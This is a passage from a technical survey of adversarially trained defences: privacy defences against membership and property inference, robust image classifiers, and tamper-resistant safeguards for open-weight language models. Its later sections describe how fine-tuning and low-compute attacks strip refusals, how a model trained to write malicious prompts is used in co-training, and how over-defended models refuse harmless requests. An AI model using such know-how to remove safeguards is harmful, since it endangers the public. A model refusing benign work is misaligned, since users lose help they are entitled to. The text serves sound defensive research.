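The most direct way to test a hypergradient is to move the released model slightly in one direction, retrain the surrogate, and divide the change in the objective by the size of the move. In the example with $\lambda=0.3$, moving $t$ from 1 to 1.01 lowers the objective by 0.00402, a slope of −0.402, which is close to the exact hypergradient of −0.4 at $t=1$. One-step unrolling gives +0.23, so the defender would move in the wrong direction. For a neural network, both training runs need the same starting weights and batches,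 because training noise could otherwise hide the effect.

Other failures show up during training.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The answers stay almost unperturbed at every λ | The run started at a stationary point, or the protection term has no gradient | Start from a small random distortion and measure the hypergradient |
| The distortion always reaches its limit | λ is below a jump in the objective | Limit the harm to users directly |
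| More unrolled steps produce a very different defence | The shorter run missed much of the clone's response | Add steps until the defence is stable, then choose λ again |
| The losses rise and fall without settling | The players are circling, or the best defence keeps switching | Slow the released model's updates and train the surrogate for longer |
| The surrogate quickly recovers when the released model is frozen | The surrogate was lagging behind | Train it further before each update |
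| Backtracking halves almost every step | The model is close to the ceiling, or the step size is too large | Check the remaining budget, then reduce the starting step or the barrier |

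## Hiding what the training data contained

A model's answers can reveal who was in its training data or what that data looked like overall. Preventing this poses the same nested problem as before, except that the inner player tries to learn about the data instead of training a clone.

### Training against a membership attacker

Membership inference works because most models are more confident about records they trained on. A typical attacker collects similar data and trains an imitation of the target, called a shadow model, on part of it. The attacker then trains a second classifier to tell from the shadow model's posteriors whether it trained on a given record, and can apply that classifier to the real model's posteriors.

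Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, put this attacker inside the defender's training loop. Let $f$ be the classifier, $D$ its training set and $D'$ a reference set of similar records outside it. The attack model $h$ sees a record $x$, its true label $y$ and its posterior, and outputs the probability that the record is a member. Its gain is

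$$G_f(h)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log h(x,y,f(x))\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D'}\big[\log\big(1-h(x,y,f(x))\big)\big],$$

and the defender solves

$$\min_f\;\Big(L_D(f)+\lambda\,\max_h G_f(h)\Big),$$

where $L_D$ is the ordinary training loss. The trade-off weight $\lambda$ multiplies the attacker's gain, so a larger value gives more privacy.

An attacker who answers 0.5 for every record has a gain of $\log\tfrac12$, about −0.69. The inner maximum cannot be lower than this, so the defender can at best reduce the attacker to guessing.

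Each round trains the attack model for several steps and then the classifier for one. Because the problem is zero-sum, this alternation gives the right gradient if the attack model is fully trained. The published algorithm simplifies the classifier's step by computing the privacy term on members only. This step makes members look more like non-members, but the calculation leaves out how it changes the non-members' posteriors.

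On a dataset of shopping records, the defence reduced the attack's accuracy from 67.6% to 51.6%, where guessing would score 50%, and lowered the classifier's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. On hospital records, it reduced the attack's accuracy from 63% to 51% and lowered the classifier's by 4.4 points. For a similar level of privacy on the shopping records, ordinary regularisation, which penalises large weights, left the classifier only 32.1% accurate, compared with 76.5% with the defence.

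Nasr and colleagues argue that no attacker can do better than the one the defender anticipated. This is true if the inner maximum covers every possible attack, but the actual inner attacker is one neural network trained for a limited time. An average attack accuracy of 51.6% can also hide a serious leak, because an attacker could reach it by knowing for certain whether 3.2% of records were in the training data and guessing at random on the rest.

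### Noise in the posterior

*MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) leaves the classifier as it is and makes small changes to its posteriors. The attacker's tool is itself a classifier that takes these posteriors as input, so the defender can use evasion against it.

The defender first trains its own membership classifier $g$ as the surrogate attacker. For each posterior $s$, it then looks for random noise $n$ that solves

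$$\min\;\big|\,\mathbb{E}[g(s+n)]-0.5\,\big|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\|n\|_1\le\varepsilon .$$

The noisy answer must also be a valid posterior with the same top class. MemGuard solves this approximately in two phases. It first finds one noise vector that brings $g$ close to 0.5, then chooses the probability of adding it so that the expected distortion stays within the budget $\varepsilon$.

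Suppose $g$ gives a 90% chance of membership to a record with posterior (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), and a 50% chance if noise changes the posterior to (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). This noise has an $\ell_1$ size of 0.56. If the budget allows an average of 0.28, the defender can add the noise half the time, which lowers the average output of $g$ from 0.9 to 0.7. The server has to store this random choice in case an attacker repeats the query.

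In tests on three datasets, Jia and colleagues found that MemGuard reduced attack accuracy more than earlier defences for the same average distortion. But the defender trains the surrogate attacker only once, and so never simulates an attacker who retrains on noisy posteriors.

Keeping the top class unchanged also fails to stop a simpler attack. An attacker who knows a record's true label can guess "member" if the model classifies the record correctly and "non-member" otherwise. If the model is 100% accurate on its training data and 80% accurate on new data, and half the records are members, the attacker is right 60% of the time, with or without MemGuard. Adversarial regularisation weakens this attack by bringing training and test accuracy closer together.

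### A bank's default rate

Some secrets concern the whole dataset. For example, a bank that sells a model for telemarketing may not want competitors to learn what share of its customers default on their loans. In a property inference attack, the attacker trains many shadow models on datasets with different default rates, then trains an attack model to predict the rate from a model's weights or outputs.

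Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models*, propose a defence against this called D-S²HARE. Its surrogate attacker adapts to the released model by giving more weight to the shadow models that resemble it. Let $F_\theta$ be what the attacker can see of the released model, either its weights or its answers to a fixed set of queries. Let $F_i$ be the same information for shadow model $i$, whose training data has the property $P_i$. In bi-level form, the defender solves

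$$\min_\theta\;\lambda L_T(\theta)-L_P\big(P,\,h_{\phi^*(\theta)}(F_\theta)\big)$$

subject to

$$\phi^*(\theta)\in\arg\min_\phi\sum_i r_i(\theta)\,\ell\big(h_\phi(F_i),P_i\big),\qquad r_i(\theta)=\frac{e^{-\|F_i-F_\theta\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|F_j-F_\theta\|^2/2\sigma^2}} .$$

Here $L_T$ is the model's loss on its own task, and $L_P$ is the attack model's error on the true property $P$. The weight $\lambda$ multiplies the task loss, so a larger $\lambda$ gives less privacy. With the paper's $\sigma^2$ of 0.75, a shadow model at a squared distance of 1.5 from the released model counts about 20 times as much as one at a squared distance of 6.

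The loop runs as follows.

1. Train 100 shadow models. Estimate another 400 by altering the training data of the first 100 and calculating how their weights would respond.
2. Train the attack model, weighting the shadow models by their similarity to the current released model.
3. Hold the attack model fixed and update the released model.
4. Recalculate the weights, retrain the attack model and return to step 3, until the released model has almost stopped changing.

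The estimate in step 1 uses an inverse Hessian, as implicit differentiation does. Using this estimate cut the defence's total running time from 544 to 142 seconds when attackers could see the weights.

Yang and colleagues tested the defence on public records from a Portuguese bank, which they randomly split 100 times between the model's owner and the attacker. The attacker had to tell whether the default rate was above or below 5%, so guessing would succeed about half the time if both cases were equally common. The table compares the full defence with two variants, all facing the adaptive attacker.

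| Defence | Attack success, weights visible | Model accuracy | Attack success, answers only | Model accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full D-S²HARE | 55% | 89.7% | 52% | 89.6% |
| Trained against an older, non-adaptive attacker | 60% | 90.0% | 61% | 89.0% |
| All shadow models trained, none estimated | 50% | 89.0% | 50% | 89.3% |

The differences are small for an experiment of this size. If each success rate comes from 100 models, an attacker who guessed by tossing a coin would score between 40% and 60% in about 95% of such experiments. The benefit of simulating an adaptive attacker is plausible but not firmly established. The accuracy figures are also a poor measure of usefulness to customers, because about 88% of the people in this dataset declined the bank's offer, and a model that always predicted "no" would be about 88% accurate.

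The quality of the defender's simulation had a clearer effect. When the defender altered at most 100 data values to make each estimated shadow model, the real attacker succeeded 67% of the time with the weights visible. Its success rate was 50% with a limit of 500 values and 66% with a limit of 1,500. Too few changes produced near-copies of the same shadow models, and too many made the estimates inaccurate, so either way the defender trained against a poor simulation of the attacker.

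Even the adaptive attacker learns only from undefended shadow models. An attacker who knew about D-S²HARE could apply it to their own shadow models and learn what defended models with high and low default rates look like.

### What the convergence theorem covers

The paper also includes a theorem stating that the loop converges. After $T$ rounds, it gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big\|\nabla L_{\text{defend}}(\theta^{(t)})\big\|^2=O\!\left(\frac1{\sqrt T}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\big\|\phi^{(T)}-\phi^*(\theta^{(T)})\big\|^2=O\!\left(\frac1{\sqrt T}\right),$$

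where $L_{\text{defend}}$ is the defender's bi-level objective. The first quantity is the average squared hypergradient, and the second is the squared distance between the attack model and its best reply. Making either bound ten times smaller takes 100 times as many rounds.

The theorem has four assumptions:

- The gradients, the attacker's best reply and the derivative of that reply all change at a limited rate (Lipschitz continuity).
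- The attacker's loss is strongly convex in the attack model's weights.
- The random noise in the gradients has limited variance.
- The defender's gradient estimates have limited size, and their systematic error in round $t$ is at most $b_t$.

The attack model in the experiments, a neural network with three hidden layers, does not meet the second assumption. Swapping two different neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. The loss therefore has at least two equally good minima, whereas a strongly convex loss has exactly one. A logistic-regression attacker with a penalty on large weights would meet the assumption.

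The proof has gaps even for such an attacker. Its final bound contains the term $2b_t^2$, which is missing from the stated rate. The rate holds only if this error term shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$. The proof also lacks a derivation of the second half of the result, about the attack model's distance from its best reply.

The theorem analyses a different algorithm from the published one. It assumes both players take small steps and the defender follows an approximate hypergradient, whereas the published loop simply alternates between the players, solving each one's problem in full. The attacker minimises its error on shadow models, while the defender maximises the attacker's error on the released model. The problem therefore isn't zero-sum, and ignoring the attack model's response can mislead the defender. So the experiments are the only real evidence that the loop settles on a good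 defence.

### An attacker with prior beliefs

How much an attacker learns also depends on what they already believed. Suppose a study releases a statistic that is 20 times as likely with a certain patient in the study as without them. An attacker who was 50% sure the patient was in the study would now be 95% sure, but one who was 1% sure would now be only 17% sure.

Zhang, Venkatesaramani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-Nash Generative Privacy Protection Against Membership Inference Attacks*, build such beliefs into the game. They protect published summary statistics instead of a classifier. For example, a genetic study might publish the share of participants who carry each of thousands of variants. An attacker who has someone's genome could use those shares to infer whether that person took part.

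The defender's network takes as input who is in the dataset and generates noise to add to the statistics. The attacker's network takes the noisy statistics and one person's data, and estimates the probability that the person is a member. The two networks train in turn, as in a generative adversarial network, where one network produces outputs and another classifies them. Unlike the standard version, this game is not zero-sum, because the defender also wants the statistics to stay accurate.

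Attackers may differ in how they weigh missing members against wrongly labelling non-members as members. To avoid guessing this preference, the defender measures privacy by the lowest expected cross-entropy any attacker could achieve, where a higher value means more privacy. If half the population are members and the statistics reveal nothing, this value is 0.69 (using natural logarithms), which is the negative of the floor in adversarial regularisation.

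The attacker's prior may be wrong, but the defender must know the true distribution of membership. The paper proves that the defence minimises the worst-case privacy loss whatever the attacker's preferences. With a trained network, this result is only approximate, but the paper shows that the approximation improves as the attacker's network gets larger. In experiments on genetic data, the trained attacker was stronger than earlier attacks, and the defence gave more privacy against it for the same utility than the baselines did, including differential privacy. These results come from statistics on yes-or-no attributes, so they may not apply to a trained classifier.

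### Filtering messages between agents

Language-model agents that work together can exchange internal numbers instead of text. A transformer, the usual type of language model, caches numbers called keys and values for the text it has processed, so that it doesn't have to process that text again. Passing this cache to another agent saves time, but the cache can contain private information that never appears in any message.

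Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *LCGuard*, train a filter that transforms each cache before an agent sends it. The surrogate attacker is a decoder that tries to reconstruct the sender's private input from the filtered caches. With filter weights $\phi$ and decoder weights $\psi$, the objective is

$$\min_\phi\max_\psi\;\; L_{\text{task}}(\phi)-\beta\,L_{\text{rec}}(\phi,\psi),$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the agents' loss on their task and $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the decoder's reconstruction loss. The trade-off weight $\beta$ multiplies the privacy term. (The main equation in the paper has a plus sign in front of $\beta$, which would reward the filter for helping the decoder, but its pseudocode has the correct minus sign.) A decoder can always ignore the caches and guess from general knowledge, so the privacy reward has a limit here too, provided the decoder is well trained.

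In one test, four agents in a chain used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The noise-based defence, ADAPT, is based on differential privacy.

| Method | Task accuracy | Helpfulness | Attack success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered caches | 72.0% | 0.780 | 87.1% |
| ADAPT | 42.0% | 0.285 | 33.2% |
| LCGuard, one link at a time | 67.1% | 0.650 | 25.9% |
| LCGuard, all links together | 71.0% | 0.710 | 21.6% |

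Training the decoder on all the caches gave better results on every measure than treating each link separately. An attacker can combine several caches to learn things that no single cache reveals, so it makes sense to give the surrogate attacker everything a real one might collect.

In a separate test, attack success rose with decoder size, from 28.5% with a small decoder to 32.0% with a medium one and 36.5% with a large one. LCGuard still helped a great deal, but attacks might succeed more often with a stronger decoder than the largest one tested.

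Some of the paper's other figures need checking. For two larger models, LLaMA-8B and Qwen3-8B, each of the five methods has the same helpfulness and attack-success scores on one benchmark as on another, to three decimal places, which is very unlikely if the measurements were independent. The Qwen3-4B results above don't have this problem.

### What differential privacy promises

All these defences are only as good as the attackers they simulate. Differential privacy avoids this dependence by limiting how much any single record can affect what the defender releases. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

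$$\Pr[M(D)\in W]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in W]+\delta$$

for every pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and every set $W$ of possible outputs. For a trained model, the usual method is DP-SGD, which caps each record's influence on every training step and adds random noise. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy and more noise. ($\varepsilon$ is now a privacy parameter, not a limit on distortion.)

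The definition doesn't mention an attacker, so it covers all of them, including those with unlimited computing power. If members and non-members are equally common, Zhang, Venkatesaramani and colleagues give a bound that limits any attack's accuracy to

$$\frac12+\frac{e^\varepsilon-1+2\delta}{2(e^\varepsilon+1)} .$$

The table applies the definition with $\delta=0$. Its last column gives the largest share of members that an attack could identify while misclassifying 1% of non-members as members.

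| $\varepsilon$ | Highest possible attack accuracy | Members identified at 1% false accusations |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

To guarantee that no attack exceeded the 51.6% success rate reported for adversarial regularisation, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.064, which would usually take a lot of noise. That guarantee would cover every attack, whereas the reported figure is for one particular attack.

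The guarantee still holds when the data is used repeatedly. Ten releases from the same data, each with $\varepsilon=0.1$, have a combined $\varepsilon$ of at most 1. However, the smallest sufficient amount of noise can be very hard to calculate. Zhang, Venkatesaramani and colleagues note that calculating how much one record can change an output is NP-hard in general, so defenders often rely on loose estimates and add more noise than they need.

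Differential privacy also doesn't guarantee that facts about the whole dataset stay hidden. Changing a bank's default rate from 4% to 6% in 10,000 records means changing 200 of them. Even at $\varepsilon=0.1$, the definition then allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of $e^{20}$, or almost 500 million. Yang and colleagues report that DP-SGD lost much more accuracy than D-S²HARE, but they were using DP-SGD to protect something that differential privacy doesn't guarantee to hide.

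### The most exposed records

The two approaches can be direct alternatives for hiding whether a record was in the training data. In 2019, Jia and colleagues cited earlier work which found that differentially private training rarely offered an acceptable trade-off between privacy and accuracy for complex models. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about differentially private training. It compared a carefully tuned version of DP-SGD with five defences that have no formal guarantee, on CIFAR-10 photographs, with every method at least 88% accurate.

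The study adapted its attacks to each defence and aimed them at the most vulnerable records instead of averaging over all records. None of the five defences protected these records effectively, and DP-SGD gave better privacy than all of them at similar accuracy. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025), which summarises this work, adds that the result holds even when DP-SGD's formal guarantee is relatively weak. With a large $\varepsilon$, DP-SGD can guarantee almost nothing in the worst case, as the table shows, while its noise still defeats known attacks.

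DP-SGD still reduces accuracy. The undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers in the extraction experiments were about 95% accurate, so 88% may mean a loss of several points, although the networks differed. The comparison covers only one dataset and five defences, so it doesn't prove that every simulated-attacker method would do worse than DP-SGD. But it does show that the average attack accuracies reported for adversarial regularisation and MemGuard are weak evidence that any particular person is safe.

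The LCGuard comparison can't settle the question for language-model agents because ADAPT's task accuracy was 29 points lower than LCGuard's. A fairer test would reduce ADAPT's noise until the two were equally accurate, then measure how often an attacker recovered the most exposed private inputs.

A simulated attacker can still help a defender who chooses differential privacy by exposing mistakes. Suppose an attack correctly identifies 10% of members and mislabels 1% of non-members as members. With $\delta=0$, this is possible only if $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. If the developer had claimed an $\varepsilon$ of 1, and the attack's success was too consistent to be luck, the code or the privacy calculation must contain an error.

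## Keeping a model reliable under altered inputs and malicious fine-tuning

Some attackers use a model's answers to train a clone or look for private data. Others try to make the model misbehave by altering its inputs or, if the developer has published its weights, by training it further. A defender can simulate this second group during training too, but the model may then be less accurate on ordinary inputs or, if it is a language model, refuse harmless requests.

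### Training on the worst small change

A digital photograph stores each colour value as a number from 0 to 255. In a typical evasion attack, the attacker changes each value by at most 8 to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Adversarial training prepares the classifier for this by solving

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

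Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier, $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label and $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the image. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single colour value. Colour values are scaled from 0 to 1, and the limit $\varepsilon$ on this norm is usually 8/255.

The standard way to approximate the inner maximum is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a small random change to the image.
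2. Calculate whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, and move every value a fixed amount in that direction.
3. Cut back any change that exceeds $\varepsilon$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often ten times, then train the classifier on the altered image.

The game is zero-sum, so by Danskin's theorem the classifier's update can treat the altered image as fixed, provided the attack has found the worst change. Training against a weak attack can leave the classifier with no protection against stronger ones. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trained one CIFAR-10 classifier against a single-step attack. By the end of training, its robust accuracy (the share of images it still got right under attack) was 94.22% against that attack and 0% against APGD, a stronger version of PGD that adjusts its own step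 size.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Training against even a good attack usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy). An example adapted from Tsipras and colleagues (2019) shows one reason. Suppose the correct label is +1 or −1, and each input has one strong feature and 100 weak ones. The strong feature equals the label 90% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each weak feature is 0.25 times the label, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.

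A classifier that averages the weak features is right 99.4% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.5 shifts that average from 0.25 on the correct side to 0.25 on the wrong side, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to 0.6%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.5 can't reverse the feature's sign. Adversarial training favours the second classifier, so ordinary users lose over nine percentage points of accuracy.

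TRADES, a method from 2019, gives clean accuracy its own term:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images, and the second penalises any change that the attacker can cause in the posterior. The trade-off weight $\lambda$ multiplies the second term, so a larger value gives more protection and usually less accuracy on unaltered images. The second term does not use the correct label and would be zero for a classifier that gave every image the same posterior, so only the first term rules out such a classifier.

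Robey and colleagues compared TRADES with plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, where undefended classifiers are about 95% accurate. Clean accuracy was 81.64% with TRADES and 83.71% with PGD training. PGD training was slightly more accurate under an APGD attack (44.36% vs. 43.34%), but TRADES was more accurate under a 40-step PGD attack (47.76% vs. 45.91%). The comparison used only one value of $\lambda$, so it doesn't show how robust TRADES could be at the same clean accuracy as PGD training.

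Larger networks do better. Robey and colleagues also tested nine leading CIFAR-10 classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The classifiers' robust accuracy ranged from 63.35% to 70.69%, so even the best, a 2023 model, was wrong on about three altered images in ten. A literature search found no comparable figures for 2025 or 2026, and the record may have risen since.

### When the attacker needs a different objective

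If the attacker and defender both optimised the number of classification errors, the game would be zero-sum. But the error count gives neither of them a useful gradient, so both normally use cross-entropy. Robey and colleagues argue that this substitution works for the defender but not for the attacker. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is never smaller than the error count, so a defender who lowers it also limits errors, but an attacker can raise it without causing any errors.

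Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two changes to an image. After the first, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each, so the answer is still correct, with a cross-entropy of 2.21. After the second, the correct class gets 0.49 and one wrong class gets 0.51. This makes the answer wrong, but the cross-entropy is 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first change and fails to cause a misclassification.

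The proposed remedy gives the attacker its own objective. If $f_\theta(x)_j$ is now the classifier's raw score for class $j$, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{j\ne y}\;\big[f_\theta(x+\delta)_j-f_\theta(x+\delta)_y\big].$$

The attacker maximises the margin by which the highest-scoring wrong class beats the correct one. The classifier is wrong when this margin is positive, so an attacker who solves this problem finds an error whenever one exists within the perturbation budget. The defender still minimises cross-entropy. Because the two objectives are no longer opposites, the problem is truly bi-level.

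The attack, BETA, runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the most successful result. Training against ten-step BETA gave a clean accuracy of 85.37% and a robust accuracy of 44.32% against APGD. Clean accuracy was 1.7 points higher than with PGD training, and robustness was almost the same. But with ten classes, BETA runs nine searches where PGD runs one, so BETA used about nine times as many attack steps in this comparison.

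BETA had a clearer benefit late in training, when it lost almost no robustness. The PGD-trained classifier's accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack peaked at 46.74% and fell to 39.90% by the end of training, a problem known as robust overfitting. With BETA, accuracy fell only from 45.67% to 45.39%. A developer using PGD training can avoid most of this drop by saving the best version of the classifier during training, but must reserve a set of test images to identify it.

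BETA's training algorithm treats the altered image as fixed when it updates the classifier. In a non-zero-sum game, this leaves out part of the hypergradient. The results therefore show that the new attack objective helps, but not how well the full bi-level problem could be solved.

Some attackers have their own objectives. A spammer, for example, wants a filter to accept spam but doesn't care whether it also blocks genuine messages. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) models this kind of attacker. The learner minimises its loss on a fixed dataset plus data that the adversary generates, while the adversary's objective covers only the data it generates.

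### Faster training and the missing response

Adversarial training is slow because it takes ten attack steps for every model update. FAST-AT, a popular shortcut, takes one large step instead. In *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show that FAST-AT solves a different problem from standard adversarial training, because it replaces the attacker's loss with a linear approximation.

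FAST-AT's attack uses only the sign of the gradient for each colour value. If that gradient rises from 3 to 3.1 when the classifier's weights change slightly, the sign is still positive and the attack stays the same. The derivative of the attack with respect to the weights is therefore zero almost everywhere. Danskin's theorem would justify ignoring this derivative if the attack found the exact worst change to the image, but a single step rarely does.

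The replacement, FAST-BAT, uses the gradient itself:

$$\delta^*(\theta)=\mathcal{P}\big(\delta_0+a\,\nabla_\delta\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta_0),y)\big),$$

where $\delta_0$ is the starting change, $a$ the step size and $\mathcal{P}$ the operation that cuts changes back to the limit. In this version, a gradient that rises from 3 to 3.1 makes the step slightly larger, and the classifier's update includes that response. Values already at the limit can't respond, so they contribute nothing. To avoid inverting a Hessian, Zhang and colleagues assume that the loss has no curvature with respect to the image, which is roughly true of common networks built from straight-line pieces.

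The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack at the same limit as in training. FAST-AT-GA adds a penalty to FAST-AT to stabilise its gradients.

| Method | Clean, limit 8/255 | Robust, limit 8/255 | Clean, limit 16/255 | Robust, limit 16/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FAST-AT | 82.39% | 41.87% | 44.15% | 12.49% |
| FAST-AT-GA | 79.71% | 43.24% | 58.29% | 17.97% |
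| PGD with two steps | 81.97% | 41.73% | 68.04% | 15.40% |
| FAST-BAT | 79.97% | 45.19% | 68.16% | 18.79% |

At the smaller limit, FAST-BAT gained about three points of robustness over FAST-AT but lost more than two points of clean accuracy. At the larger limit, it was far better than FAST-AT on both measures. Two-step PGD had almost the same clean accuracy as FAST-BAT there but was three points less robust, so much of the gain in clean accuracy doesn't depend on the bi-level calculation, though the extra robustness may. One pass through the training data took 61 seconds with FAST-BAT and 23 with FAST-AT.

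### Safeguards that survive further training

With an open-weight language model, whose weights anyone can download, a few steps of fine-tuning are often enough to remove the refusals. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, try to prevent this with a method called TAR. An inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, and an outer loop looks for starting weights from which that fine-tuning fails:

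$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ denotes the weights after a simulated attack, which the defender draws from a varied set. The tamper-resistance loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the attacked model is still safe. The second term is meant to keep the model useful to ordinary users. It combines the usual language-modelling loss on harmless text with a penalty for moving the model's internal activations away from their earlier values. In the tests on hazardous knowledge, the tamper-resistance weight $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ was 3 or 4 and the second term's weight $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ was 1.

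For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues choose an $L_{\text{TR}}$ that rewards entropy, so the attacked model should spread its probabilities widely over possible next words. This eventually held the attacker back through the whole simulated run. The attacker still minimises cross-entropy, so the problem is bi-level. They also tried the attacker's loss with a minus sign, which would make the game zero-sum, but the model learned to make the attacker's loss very high for only the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered.

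Unrolling the attack would take too much memory for a model with eight billion weights, so TAR approximates the gradient. The attacked weights are $\theta+\Delta(\theta)$, where $\Delta$ is the total change from fine-tuning, and TAR ignores how $\Delta$ depends on $\theta$. It calculates the gradient of $L_{\text{TR}}$ at the attacked weights and uses it to update the original weights.

This approximation can greatly overstate the defender's influence. Suppose the model has one weight, and each fine-tuning step closes 5% of the remaining gap to the attacker's target. After the 64 steps that TAR simulates, only about 4% of any change to the starting weight remains, but the approximation counts all of it. The approximation still gives the right direction for the defender's update in this example, but in a model with billions of weights, some changes fade faster than others, so the direction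 can be wrong too.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. The hazardous questions are a proxy for expert knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. The last two columns show averages over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, usually of 500 steps. LLMU is an earlier method for removing knowledge.

| Subject | General knowledge, no defence | General knowledge, TAR | Hazardous, no defence | Hazardous after attack, LLMU | Hazardous after attack, TAR |
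|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biosecurity | 67.3% | 54.7% | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 68.2% | 56.5% | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% | 60.7% | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% |

TAR kept scores on hazardous knowledge much closer to guessing than LLMU did, even though the test attacks were longer than the simulated ones. But it lowered general-knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points, a quarter of the original model's margin over guessing. This is a large loss for people who downloaded the model for harmless work.

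The method was less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model still gave harmful answers in 63.9% of tests (61.7% according to the paper's text), compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The TAR model's score for conversation quality fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that protection varied when attackers used training methods or settings unlike the simulated ones. In independent tests reported in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) also found several ways in which such safeguards and their evaluations can fail. They caution against relying on the safeguards in their current state and advise researchers to limit their claims to precisely defined attackers.

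### After TAR

SEAM, a method from 2025, tries to make malicious fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. As Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) explain in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, it trains the model so that the loss gradients for harmful and harmless text point in opposite directions. For example, if these gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(-0.8,0.6)$, a step of 0.1 down the first lowers the loss on harmful text but raises the loss on harmless text by about 0.08. SEAM doesn't simulate a whole attack, so it guarantees this conflict only near the released weights, and an attacker moves away from them with every step.

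TAR and SEAM also assume that an attacker must fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues found that attacks that need little compute and no fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers from below 10% in most tests to between 16% and 96%. TAR resisted these attacks better than SEAM, but both generally made models worse at following ordinary instructions. Kuo and colleagues' addition, ART, includes one of these attacks in the training objective and reduces their success by 10 to 20%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning does not fully measure protection.

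A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the original training data, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* calls this the biggest advance in the field so far, but says the remaining barriers to attackers are low. Filtering doesn't need a simulated attacker, but it has to happen before training, so it can't protect a finished model.

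### Rewarding help as well as refusal

When a company keeps a model's weights private, attackers have to rely on prompts. The company can train a second language model to write malicious prompts and train its own model to resist them. The simplest way for the model to resist is to refuse every request, so the company also has to reward it for being useful.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, present a method of this kind called AdvGRPO. The defender maximises

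$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[1-A\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{benign}}\big[H\big],$$

where $A$ measures how far an answer fulfils the attacker's harmful request and $H$ how helpful an answer to a harmless request is. A separate language model scores both from 0 to 1. Refusing everything earns 1 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, a total of 1. A model that scores 0.9 for safety and 0.95 for helpfulness earns 1.85, so it gains by telling the two kinds of request apart.

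The attacker and defender train in turns, with one fixed while the other learns. For each request, the method generates several attempts and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The attacker trains alone first, because if every attack failed completely, all the defender's answers would get the same score and the defender would learn nothing. The method also rescales the safety and helpfulness rewards separately so that neither outweighs the other.

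The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, as the defender. The table compares it with defenders from two earlier co-training methods, Self-RedTeam and AdvGame. The first three result columns show how often harmful prompts succeeded, so lower is better. The next two show how often the model answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. MMLU tests general knowledge.

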